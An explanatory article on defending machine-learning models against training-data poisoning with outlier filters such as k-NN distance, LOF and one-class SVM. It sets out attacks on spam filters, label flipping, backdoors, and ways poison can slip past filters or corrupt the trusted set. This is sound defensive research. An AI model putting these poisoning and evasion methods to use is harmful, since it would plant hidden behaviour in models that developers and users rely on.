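# Outlier and distance-threshold filters against poisoned training data

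## Poisoned training data and the idea of filtering it

Developers train a machine-learning model by collecting examples, called the training set, and adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) until its outputs fit the examples well. Anyone who can add or alter examples in the training set therefore has some influence over the finished model. A poisoning attack is the deliberate abuse of that influence. The attacker needs access only to some of the data, not to the model or the training code.

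One of the oldest defences is to filter the data before training. The filter gives each training example, or point, an outlier score that measures how unusual it looks, and removes every point that scores above a threshold. The model then trains on the remaining points.

Spam detection is the usual example of the attack because a spam detector has to keep learning. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a program that sorts incoming mail into spam, ham (legitimate mail) and unsure, and that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by then. SpamBayes learns from labelled messages, giving a word a higher spam score the more often it has appeared in spam and the less often in ham. It then classifies a new message by the scores of its most informative words. The language of both spam and ham changes, so an organisation that uses such a program retrains it regularly, say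 every week, on the mail its users have received, including mail from attackers.

The crudest attack in the study used messages that each contained an English word list of 98,568 words. The victim correctly labels such a message as spam, and at the next retraining every word on the list, including those used in ordinary business letters, becomes slightly stronger evidence of spam. With 101 of these messages in a training set of 10,000 (about 1%), SpamBayes performed so badly that most users would have had no reason to keep using it. A narrower version, the focused attack, uses only words that the attacker expects in one particular message. For example, a contractor could try to get a rival's bid filtered out by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the rival's company, products and staff. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the target's words, SpamBayes changed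 its classification of 60% of the 20 target messages.

### Kinds of attack

Much of the vocabulary for such attacks comes from the same group at Berkeley. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) separated causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, in which the attacker leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the finished model gets wrong. A spammer who swaps a suspicious word for a rarer synonym is making an exploratory attack. "Causative attack" is the older name for a poisoning attack, and much of the later literature calls exploratory attacks evasion. Filtering the training data can help only against poisoning, because an evasion attack adds nothing to the training set.

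Attacks also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they are meant to change. A targeted attack is meant to change the output on particular inputs, as when the contractor suppresses one bid. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the error on ordinary inputs, as in the dictionary attack. Barreno and colleagues treated this difference as a spectrum.

They also distinguished attacks that let harmful inputs through from attacks that get legitimate inputs blocked. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of the first kind. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts contain the same words, so a spam filter that looks only at single words cannot tell them apart. If it learns that the harmless message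 is legitimate, it will let the pitch through too.

In label flipping, the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged but gives some of them wrong labels, so that an image of a handwritten 7 enters the training set labelled as a 1. This takes no skill in crafting inputs, only a way to influence the labelling. Labels are often unreliable even without an attacker. Collections of malware samples, for instance, contain frequent labelling errors.

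In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that a human checker would accept. Attackers usually alter the input slightly, so that it still matches its label to a human but the model's internal representation of it is close to that of something else. The dictionary messages also roughly fit this definition, since they really were spam.

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. It appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The trigger can be a small patch or faint pattern in an image, or a rare word, a sentence or a writing style in a text. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

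The early studies dealt mostly with spam and network intrusion. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, find the risk in far more places. Developers train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and image generators, on huge collections that include unverified sources. Attackers can also poison the data used in instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests, and the examples that customers upload to commercial fine-tuning services. In federated learning, where many participants train one model jointly, a single compromised participant can bias it. The survey also names graph data, time series and biomedical language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, add models that combine images and text. An attacker can poison the component that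 reads the images, or the matching of pictures to words, so that a picture of one thing produces text about another. Wang and Luan judge that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors. They base this on papers from 2021 and 2022.

### The game between attacker and defender

A defence that stops the dictionary attack may fail against a different one, so researchers model poisoning as a game to reason about all possible attacks at once. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) starts the game with n clean points from the true source of the data. The attacker looks at them and adds εn poisoned points of his choosing. The defender receives all the points without being told which are poisoned, and trains a model on them. The defender tries to minimise the model's loss on fresh clean data, a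 measure of how badly it predicts, while the attacker tries to maximise it.

The poison fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. With 1,000 clean points and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 30 poisoned points, which make up 2.9% of the resulting 1,030. Some authors instead report poison as a share of the full set, but the two figures are nearly the same when ε is small.

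The attacker can add training points but cannot change existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this assumption because services constantly collect new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, and a user account is enough to contribute, whereas changing stored records would require breaking into the system. The attacker is also assumed to know the clean data, the training procedure and the filter, including its threshold. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) further assumes that the attacker knows the test data used to evaluate the defender's model.

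Real attackers will rarely know this much. The assumption follows an old rule of computer security, dating to Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. A determined attacker can often work out the details of a system by probing it. However, a filter that fails against an all-knowing attacker may still stop most of the people who try, and the game's results are little help in estimating how many.

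The value of ε limits the attacker. Koh and colleagues keep it at 3% or less in their experiments because real attackers may control only a small part of the data. Kearns and Li proved in 1993, as Barreno and colleagues recount, that an attacker with free control over a share of the training examples can in general keep a learner from reaching an error rate e if that share is at least e/(1 + e). For a target error of 10%, that is about 9% of the data. The theorem describes the worst case in an abstract model of learning, so a particular data set may be much easier to defend, or a particular learner much easier to break.

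### Why the most damaging poison drifts away from the data

The attacker's task in this game is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Write C for the clean training set, P for the poison, V for a separate set of clean data on which the attacker measures the damage, and L(θ; S) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on a data set S. Without a filter in the way, the attacker wants to

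maximise L(θ(P); V) over all sets P of εn points,

where θ(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P).

The second line is the defender's ordinary training on clean and poisoned data together. The first line is the attacker's search for the poison that makes the outcome of that training as bad as possible. Each change to P changes the trained model, so the attacker has to solve the defender's problem again for every candidate P. Such nested problems, called bi-level problems, are in general intractable to solve exactly, even when the defender's training problem is easy.

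Attackers therefore settle for a good solution and approach it in small steps. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018), the attacker starts from a genuine point, flips its label, and then moves the point while keeping the new label fixed. At every step, the attacker trains the model and finds the direction in which a small move of the point would increase the loss on V.

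The poisoned point is not in V, so it affects the loss on V only through the parameters. The attacker therefore has to calculate how the loss on V changes with the parameters and how the parameters change with the point. Training ends where the slope of the training loss is zero, so after a small move of the point, the parameters must shift by just enough to bring the slope back to zero. This condition gives the shift in closed form if the loss is smooth and its matrix of second derivatives is invertible. The attacker then moves the point in the direction that increases the loss on V. If the move produces an impossible input, such as a pixel brighter than white, he replaces it with the nearest possible one. He repeats these steps until the loss on V stops growing.

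Nothing in the procedure keeps the point near the real data, and moving it away can increase its effect on the classifier. Suppose the defender uses squared error to fit a linear classifier, which separates two classes by a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Each training point's pull on the classifier's weights is then the error on that point multiplied by the point's coordinates. Both factors can be large far from the data, so an attacker who can add only a few points gets the most effect from each by placing it far away.

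Paudice and colleagues show this on a small artificial problem. Two classes of points lie in a plane, each a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.6 in each direction, one centred at (1.5, 0) and the other at (−1.5, 0). They train on 25 points from each cloud and measure the damage on another 100,000 from each. The attacker may add a single point within the square that runs from −4 to 4 on both axes. The damage grows as this point moves away from the genuine data, so the attack places it on the edge of the square. Adding it to the 50 clean points shifts the dividing line markedly. Without the square, the best position could lie arbitrarily far out.

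Every place on the edge of the square is at least 2.5 units, or more than three standard deviations, from both centres. In a cloud of this shape, only about one genuine point in 180 is that far from its own centre, so a defender who looked only at distances would have good reason to discard a point on the edge.

In real data, a poisoned point can take only certain values, since a word is either in a message or not and a pixel value has a fixed range. Paudice and colleagues ran the same attack on spam and handwritten digits within such limits, and the poisoned points still stood out enough for a nearest-neighbour filter to undo most of the damage.

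### From data sanitisation to a distance filter

Cleaning training data automatically was by then a familiar idea in network security, where it was called data sanitisation. Later authors usually credit *Casting out Demons*, a 2008 paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, although their *Data Sanitization* had used the term the year before. Both papers dealt with anomaly sensors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the recorded traffic a sensor trains on already contains a worm, the sensor learns to treat the worm as normal and never reports it.

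Their remedy was to cut the recording into slices of three to five hours and train a small model on each. The small models then vote on every packet, and any packet that too many of them flag as abnormal is dropped before the final training. In the earlier paper's preliminary experiments, a sensor called Anagram missed all 99 worm packets in the test traffic after training on the raw recording. After training on the filtered recording, it caught all 99, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%. A second sensor, Payl, went from catching none to catching about 77%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.84% to 6.64%. The method relies on each attack being confined to a few slices. The researchers pointed out that a long-lasting attack would contaminate all the small models.

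Nelson and colleagues tried another test on their poisoned mail. They trained the filter with and without each message, and rejected the message if including it lowered accuracy too much on mail with known labels. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary-attack message and flagged no harmless ones, but it could not distinguish focused-attack messages from ordinary spam, because their harm appears only when the filter classifies a message that has not yet arrived.

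Retraining for every single example is also very slow on large data sets, as Paudice and colleagues object. A distance is much cheaper to compute. Koh and colleagues describe a whole family of filters by the same four steps:

1. Compute the scores. The defender derives a reference from the data, for example the centroid of each class, which is the average of all its points. Each point then receives an outlier score, for example its distance from the centroid of the class that its label names.
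2. Set the threshold. The defender usually does this for each class separately, so that a chosen share of the points, say the most extreme 5%, exceeds it. The feasible set consists of all points, real or imaginable, that the filter would let through.
3. Remove every training point that lies outside the feasible set.
4. Train the model on the remaining points in the usual way.

Filters differ mainly in the first step. The score may be the distance to a centroid or to a near neighbour. The defender may measure that distance in raw inputs, such as pixel values and word counts, or in the internal representation of a neural network. The coordinates the defender chooses are the filter's feature space.

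The source of the reference point also matters. If the defender computes the centroid from the same data he wants to clean, the poison can shift the centroid. Steinhardt and colleagues call this a data-dependent defence. In a fixed defence, the poison cannot influence the feasible set; an example is a rule that admits only documents made up of approved words. As a practical compromise, Paudice and colleagues build the filter only from a small part of the data, which they assume the defender can check by hand. They warn that the filter itself can be poisoned if poison gets into this trusted set.

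With a filter in place, a poisoned point affects training only if it lies in the feasible set, which is the set of points the filter accepts. An attacker who ignores the filter will lose most of their points, while one who accounts for it will look for the most harmful points that still pass.

Koh and colleagues argue for filtering by considering the attacker's options. Poison that resembles the clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker who wants an effect has to add something different, and the defender can look for that difference. The two-Gaussian example supports this argument, as does the dictionary attack, in which 204 attack messages, 2% of the total, contained about seven times as many words as the entire original training set. A crude check on message length would have exposed them, although Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adjust to it.

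But the argument shows only that harmful points must differ from clean ones in some way. A distance filter works only if they differ in distance, and they may not. Flipping a label leaves the input unchanged, and a trigger may alter only a few of an image's pixels. Paudice and colleagues found flipped labels much harder to detect than the points their optimised attack produced, even though the optimised points did more damage when no filter was used.

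## Scoring points by distance to their nearest neighbours

The centroid is a poor reference for some classes. Some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem and others write it without one, so the average of all 7s resembles neither form. A nearest-neighbour filter instead compares each point with the few trusted examples most similar to it. A barred 7 passes if the trusted set contains several other barred 7s, even if all of them lie far from the class average.

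Paudice and colleagues tested filters of this kind in 2018, in what they believed was the first systematic study of outlier detection as a defence against poisoning. The defender builds the filter from a small, hand-checked set of trusted data and uses it to screen new data before each retraining.

### The filter step by step

1. Split the trusted set by label, for example into spam and legitimate mail. The remaining steps treat each class separately.
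2. Score every trusted point by how far it lies from the other trusted points in its class.
3. Choose a percentile of these scores as the threshold for the class. At the 95th percentile, 95% of the trusted points score no higher than the threshold, so the defender can expect to keep about 95% of the genuine points in new data.
4. Score each new point against the trusted points of the class that its label names, and remove it if the score exceeds that class's threshold.

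The filter does not use the classifier, so it works with any training method. Unlike an earlier defence for logistic regression, it also does not need an estimate of how much poison the data contain. Lowering the percentile makes the filter stricter but also removes more genuine points.

For example, suppose the trusted points of one class lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each point's score is its distance to the second-nearest trusted point, not counting itself. The points at 0 and 4 score 2, and the three between them score 1. The defender sets the threshold at the largest trusted score, 2. A new point at 3.5 is 0.5 from both 3 and 4, so it scores 0.5 and the filter keeps it. A new point at 9 is 5 from the nearest trusted point and 6 from the second-nearest, so it scores 6 and the filter removes it.

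### Five ways to score a point

Paudice and colleagues compared five outlier scores. The table below gives the rough number of arithmetic steps for each, leaving out constant factors. In the table, n is the number of trusted points, d is the number of coordinates of each point, and s is the size of a random sample. Paudice and colleagues do not define m, but the counts make sense if it is the number of points to score.

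| Score | What it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance | Distance to the k-th nearest trusted point | nmd |
| Repeated sampling | Distance to the k-th nearest point in a fresh sample of s trusted points | smd |
| One-time sampling | Distance to the nearest point in a single sample of s trusted points | smd |
| Local outlier factor | How thinly populated the point's surroundings are compared with those of its neighbours | n²md |
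| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary fitted to the trusted points | md |

The line example uses the k-NN distance as its score, with k = 2, and Paudice and colleagues used k = 5. The k-NN distance grew out of an older definition by Knorr and Ng, in which a point is an outlier if at least a given share of the data lies farther from it than a given distance. The user had to choose that distance in advance, and the definition did not rank the outliers. Ramaswamy and colleagues solved both problems in 2000 by using the distance to the k-th neighbour as a score.

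k-NN distance is slow to compute because every new point is compared with every trusted one. In 2006, Wu and Jermaine reduced the computation by drawing a new random sample of trusted points for each point to be scored. Sugiyama and Borgwardt simplified this further in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling* (2013) by drawing one sample at the start, using it for all points, and measuring each point's distance to the nearest point in the sample. Paudice and colleagues used samples of 20 points for both methods.

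Sugiyama and Borgwardt found that one-time sampling with only 20 points worked best on average over 14 real and two artificial data sets. They measured how well each score ranked the true outliers at the top, on a scale from 0 to 1. One-time sampling averaged 0.534, the full k-NN distance 0.453 and repeated sampling 0.410. One-time sampling was also much faster, taking about 3.5 seconds on a set of 4.9 million network records, whereas an accelerated version of k-NN distance took 31 days.

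They explain the success of small samples with a short calculation. Suppose at least a share α of all points lies farther than some distance δ from an outlier. If none of the s sampled points falls within δ of the outlier, it scores above δ, and the chance of this is α^s. Now take a cluster of normal points that all lie within δ of one another, and let β be the share of the data outside the cluster. If at least one sampled point falls in the cluster, all of its members score below δ. The chance of that is 1 − β^s. Sugiyama and Borgwardt conclude that the outlier scores higher than the whole cluster with a probability of at least

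α^s (1 − β^s).

A larger sample is more likely to include a point from the cluster, but also more likely to include something close to the outlier, such as another outlier. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.5, the best sample size is 6, which gives a bound of about 0.93. With 100 sampled points, the bound falls to 0.37. In a poisoning filter, the main benefit of sampling is speed, and a large sample is less risky because it comes from a trusted set that should contain no poison.

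Sampling did less well in a later comparison by Lucic, Bachem and Krause (2016), *Linear-Time Outlier Detection via Sensitivity*. They ran the full k-NN distance to completion on ten data sets, and it ranked the outliers better than one-time sampling on all ten. They also warn that when some groups in the data are much larger than others, a random sample will probably miss the small ones. If a company receives a few invoices among thousands of newsletters, a sample of 20 legitimate messages may contain no invoices, and every genuine invoice will then look like an outlier.

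The local outlier factor, or LOF, deals with a different weakness of k-NN distance, which is that one distance can be large in a crowded region and small in a sparse one. Write d_k(y) for the distance from a trusted point y to its own k-th neighbour. The score of x takes three calculations:

reach(x, y) = the larger of d_k(y) and the distance from x to y

ρ(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, y) over the k nearest neighbours y of x)

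LOF(x) = (average of ρ(y) over the same neighbours) / ρ(x)

The quantity ρ is a local density, which is high where points lie close together. A score near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means they are much sparser. In the line example, the trusted points score at most 1.25, the new point at 3.5 scores 1, and the point at 9 scores 3.67. LOF therefore classifies the points in this example the same way as k-NN distance.

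The two filters give different results if the class also has a second, more scattered group of trusted points at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. The k-NN distances in this group are 10 or 20, so the largest trusted score rises from 2 to 20, and the k-NN filter now keeps the point at 9, which still scores 6. Multiplying all distances in a group by ten does not change its LOF scores, so the largest trusted LOF remains 1.25 and the LOF filter still removes the point at 9.

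This precision requires a lot of computation. Sugiyama and Borgwardt, and Lucic and colleagues, name this as LOF's main drawback, since the computation grows with the square of the number of points. Paudice and colleagues give a figure with an additional factor m, as if the filter recomputed the densities of all trusted points for every new point. Computing them once and storing them would reduce this to about n²d + nmd.

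A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around typical data using only typical examples. It looks for a plane that separates most of the trusted points from the origin with the widest possible margin. The score is ρ − w·x, where w is the direction perpendicular to the plane and ρ, here an offset and not a density, fixes the plane's position. After training, the filter needs only one weighted sum per new point. The method can also fit a curved boundary with a kernel, a function that replaces the ordinary product of two points. Paudice and colleagues did not use a kernel, so their boundary was flat, and a point any distance beyond it on the side away from the origin still counted as normal.

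### Results on spam and handwritten digits

The spam experiments used Spambase, a standard collection of 4,601 emails. Paudice and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 4,100, and described each email by 54 features that record whether a particular word or character occurs in it. They split the data at random ten times. Each split had 200 emails for training the classifier, 200 trusted emails for building the filter, 400 for the attacker to measure the damage, and the rest for testing. At a poison fraction of 20%, the attacker added 40 messages to the 200 training emails.

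The second task was to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7 in images from the MNIST collection. Each image has 784 pixels, each used as a feature. The classifier trained on 800 images, the filter used a separate 800 trusted images, and the attacker had 1,000 for measuring the damage. Poisoning at 20% meant adding 160 images.

Both tasks used a linear classifier and poison from the optimised attack described earlier. The error rates below are averages over the ten splits, with the threshold at the 99th percentile.

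| Filter | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| k-NN distance | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| One-time sampling | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.079 |
| One-class SVM | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.078 |

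On Spambase, k-NN distance and LOF stopped the attack completely. With each filter, the error rate stayed the same to three decimals at every poison level from 0 to 20%, which suggests that both removed every poisoned message. The one-class SVM was the weakest filter, perhaps because its flat boundary accepted points at any distance on one side, although Paudice and colleagues did not investigate this.

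The filters prevented most of the damage on MNIST too, but the error remained at almost twice its clean level. Most of the remaining increase appeared with the first 5% of poison, when the error with k-NN distance was already 0.062. Some poisoned images may have passed the filter. Another possible cause is the classifier's regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps it from fitting the training data too closely. Paudice and colleagues chose the strength of this penalty on training data that already contained the attack's starting points. If the filtered classifier kept the same penalty, removing the poison could not correct that choice.

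The regularisation also affects how much weight to give the unfiltered error of 0.391. Paudice and colleagues used the same penalty strength for every amount of poison, and they suspected that this contributed to the wide variation between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.160. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, later showed that a fixed penalty makes such attacks look more damaging than they need be. When the defender set the penalty with a small trusted set, its strength rose with the amount of poison, which reduced the harm. A defender who tuned the classifier this way might therefore have had an error below 0.391 without any filter, which would have left less error for the filter to remove.

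LOF performed best on Spambase and worst on MNIST. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating densities in high dimensions. But the gap on MNIST depended heavily on the threshold. At the 99th percentile, LOF's error was nearly the same as the one-class SVM's and only 0.009 higher than that of k-NN distance, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either result. At the 90th percentile, LOF's error rose to 0.155, compared with 0.079 for k-NN distance.

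LOF is not always at a disadvantage when data have many coordinates. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, compared it with the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. They measured the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal point, so guessing gives 0.5. On a data set with 4,970 features and 3,850 points, LOF reached 0.68 and the average distance 0.57. On a cancer data set with 30 features, LOF reached 0.81 and the average distance 0.98. Their anomalies were not poison and they used larger values of k, so the results do not carry over directly, but they make it doubtful that the number of coordinates alone explains the MNIST results.

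Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) independently found that this kind of poison is easy to detect. Their paper, *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used the 2015 attack by Xiao and colleagues that Paudice and colleagues had also built on. For each of three data sets, covering spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress, Frederickson's group mixed two poisoned points with 40 genuine ones. Distance to the nearest neighbour and a one-class SVM both gave the poisoned points the highest outlier scores.

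Neither study's standard attack accounted for a filter, so the experiments show only that nearest-neighbour filters stop an attacker who does not expect them. When Frederickson and colleagues limited how far their attack could move a point from the genuine data, most of the poisoned points no longer had the highest scores.

### Flipped labels

A nearest-neighbour filter can catch a flipped label because it compares each point with the trusted points of its labelled class. If an attacker takes a genuine point from another class at 12 on the line and gives it the label of the class at 0 to 4, the point scores 9 and the filter removes it. But classes often lie close together or overlap. A point from another class at 5 would score only 2 with the same false label, which does not exceed the threshold, so the filter would keep it.

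Paudice and colleagues tested two versions of label flipping against one-time sampling with the threshold at the 99th percentile. In the random version, the attacker flipped the labels of randomly chosen training points. At 20% on Spambase, this raised the error to 0.180 without a filter and 0.149 with one, so the filter prevented a little under half of the added error. With the filter in place, random flipping did more harm than the optimised attack, which had to retrain the classifier at every step and reached an error of only 0.116.

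In the informed version, the attacker trained a classifier on clean data, then flipped the labels that would produce the largest squared errors. The filter worked well against this attack on MNIST but had only a limited effect on Spambase. Random flips are less aggressive, but Paudice and colleagues found them harder to detect because the flipped points lie closer, on average, to genuine points with the same label.

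They also tried a defence designed for wrong labels, which keeps all the data and corrects the training loss for an assumed rate of label errors. It gave partial protection against random flips on MNIST. On Spambase, its average error was higher than that of a classifier with no defence.

### What the trusted data could achieve alone

The experiments gave the defender an unusually large trusted set, the same size as the training set (200 emails or 800 images). The trusted examples had reliable labels, since the filter had to divide them by class, but the classifier never trained on them. The obvious alternative is to discard the untrusted data and train on the trusted set alone.

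Paudice and colleagues did not compare their filters with training on the trusted set alone, but the result can be estimated from their figures. The trusted set and the clean training set were random samples of equal size from the same data, so a classifier should perform about equally well when trained on either. Without poison, training on 200 Spambase emails gave an error of 0.112, and training on 800 MNIST images gave 0.037. The trusted set alone should therefore have matched the best filters on Spambase. On MNIST, it should have roughly halved the error that remained after filtering, provided the defender chose the penalty on clean data. Attacks on the untrusted data could not have affected either result.

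The defender could also have trained on the trusted set together with the untrusted points that passed the filter, which would have doubled the amount of data. The filter is worth using only if those points improve on what the trusted set achieves alone. *Mendata* (2023), a later defence that cleans manipulated training data, tests this by including a baseline model trained only on the examples that a detector picked out as reference data.

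A filter has more to offer when the trusted set is small and the untrusted set is large. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports the accuracy of image classifiers trained on different fractions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained on a clean tenth of the photographs reached 82.3%, compared with 92.5% for a clean half and 93.9% for a clean four fifths. Filling the rest of the training set with poisoned photographs did not significantly improve accuracy and often reduced it. A defender with only the clean tenth could therefore gain up to 11.6 percentage points by recovering enough clean photographs from an untrusted collection.

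But a small trusted set also makes a poorer filter, because genuine new points lie farther from their neighbours and the defender has fewer scores from which to set a threshold. Paudice and colleagues did not vary the size of their trusted set, but *De-Pois* (2021) did so for another defence built from trusted data. That defence's standard trusted set was 20% of the size of the original data, and detection became less accurate as that share fell.

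Missing even one poisoned point when checking the trusted set can let others through the filter. Suppose the defender in the line example overlooks a poisoned point at 9 and includes it in the trusted set. Its second-nearest trusted point is 6 away, so the largest trusted score, which sets the threshold, rises from 2 to 6. A new poisoned point at 9 then has its two nearest trusted neighbours at distances 0 and 5, so it scores 5 and passes.

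A threshold below the largest score would reduce this risk, but other defences that rely on trusted data have proved just as sensitive to poison in that data. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that a single poisoned example in the trusted set made one detector that examines images' frequency patterns perform worse than random guessing. The accuracy of *De-Pois* fell by 10% on average across three data sets when its trusted data contained poison.

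*SAGE* (2026) addresses the same problem, citing earlier work in which five defences of this type collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poison. It proposes judging the remaining data against a small set of examples that someone has individually checked and labelled, some clean and some poisoned. Investigations of attacks already produce such labels, but defences that compare new data only with clean examples discard the poisoned examples.

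## Setting the threshold, and what is lost with it

An outlier score only ranks the points. The defender still has to decide how many of the highest-ranked ones to remove, usually without knowing how much of the data is poisoned, if any.

### Ways to choose the cut

The percentile rule of Paudice and colleagues fixes the expected loss of clean data at about 5% for the 95th percentile, whether or not there is an attack. This holds only if the trusted points resemble the data being filtered. If legitimate mail changes after the defender collects the trusted set, genuine messages will score higher and the filter will remove more than 5% of them. High percentiles also depend on very few points. With 100 trusted points in a class, one or two scores determine the 99th percentile.

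A defender without trusted data can discard a fixed share of the incoming data. Steinhardt and colleagues, for example, chose thresholds that removed 30%. If there is no attack, all the discarded data is genuine. If the share is smaller than the amount of poison, some poison stays in even when the filter ranks all of it as more suspicious than the genuine data. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor called BadCLIP++ by poisoning 20% of a collection of image-text pairs. Removing a fixed 5% of the pairs could eliminate at most a quarter of the poison, and the backdoor still worked in 97.6% of trials.

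Other defences require an estimate of how many training points are poisoned. TRIM, a 2018 defence for linear regression, takes this number, m, as an input. It trains a model, ranks all points by their loss, drops the m points with the highest loss and retrains, repeating until the selection stops changing. TRIM leaves poison in if m is too low and removes genuine points if m is too high. Paudice and colleagues criticise an earlier defence of this kind on the grounds that defenders can rarely know the number and that a wrong value does significant harm, especially when there is no attack. Experiments can hide this difficulty. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points to show its best possible performance.

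A defender can also set the threshold at a break in the scores. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, train a classifier on all the data and sort the points by the probability it gives to their labels. They cut where the sorted probabilities rise most steeply, then retrain and repeat. The method estimates the fraction of poisoned points instead of needing it in advance. The paper allows for data without any poison, but the sorted probabilities always have a steepest rise, so the rule always removes something.

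TraceGuard, the filter of Li and colleagues, ranks the examples in five ways and counts how many times each lands in the top tenth. For each candidate share p of the data, it calculates a contrast c, which is the average count among the top-ranked share minus the average among the rest. It picks the p with the largest p(c − 2), then refines the selection. When 20% of the data was poisoned, the BadCLIP++ backdoor worked in only 4.0% of trials after filtering. But TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the examples in poison-free collections from a single source, and 20% of those in a poison-free mixture of sources. If no candidate share has enough contrast, it uses the smallest, so it never reports a collection as clean.

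*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends the retraining test that Nelson and colleagues tried on single messages. Its method temporarily removes groups of suspected points and checks fairness as well as accuracy on a clean validation set. Like the earlier test, it could miss a targeted attack whose harm does not show up on that set.

### Most of what a filter removes may be clean

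Suppose a data set of 100,000 points contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poison while removing 5% of the clean points. It discards 900 poisoned points and 4,950 clean ones, so only about 15% of what it removes is poison. In general, if π is the poisoned share of the whole set, r the share of the poison that the filter catches and f the share of the clean points that it removes, the proportion of poison among the removed points is

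πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table keeps r at 90% and f at 5% and varies the number of poisoned points among the 100,000.

| Poisoned points | Clean points removed | Poisoned points removed | Poison among the removed | Poisoned points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4,950 | 900 | 15.4% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 66.7% | 1,000 |

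The defender therefore learns little from the number of removed points about whether an attack took place. The filter removes 5,850 points when the data contains 1,000 poisoned points, and 5,000 when it contains none. Someone checking the 5,850 points by hand would have to restore more than five clean points for every poisoned one. Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof that a contributor acted maliciously.

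A looser threshold increases the share of removed points that are poison. If the filter removed only 1% of the clean points and still caught 90% of the poison, nearly half of the points it removed would be poison. But a looser threshold usually catches less poison too.

### How much remaining poison is too much

In the example with 1,000 poisoned points, 100 remain among 94,150, or about 0.1% of the training set. That is often tolerable in an indiscriminate attack, where the poison has to outweigh the clean data over a wide range of inputs, but a targeted attack has to change the output on only a few. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) compared eleven published attacks. All seven indiscriminate ones used many poisoned points, while two of the four targeted ones could also work with a single point. Jagielski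 and colleagues found that around 50 points are needed for one target input when the victim trains a neural network from scratch, so the 100 remaining points could be enough for two such targets.

Li and colleagues' results show that an attack can still succeed when a defence misses only a small share of the poison. Against an attack called BadCLIP, TraceGuard caught 99.2% of the poison, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.06%. Against ToxicTextCLIP, it caught 91.3%, and the success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of ToxicTextCLIP, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left a success rate of 79.0%, while removing all of it left 1.55%.

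Because some poison may resemble clean data too closely to be found, Hong and colleagues propose limiting the influence of every training point instead of removing any. They used a training method from privacy research that caps how much each example can change the model in one step and adds random noise. The method halved the damage from random label flipping and stopped a targeted attack that used one poisoned point. Targeted attacks that could use several poisoned points needed more of them to succeed. The method did little against a strong indiscriminate attack, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

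### Rare but genuine points

A filter removes unusual clean points, so losing 5% of a large data set to it can do more harm than losing a random 5%, which usually does little. In the example, the 4,950 clean points removed could include an entire genuine subgroup of 1,000, and the defender would still measure a clean loss of 5%.

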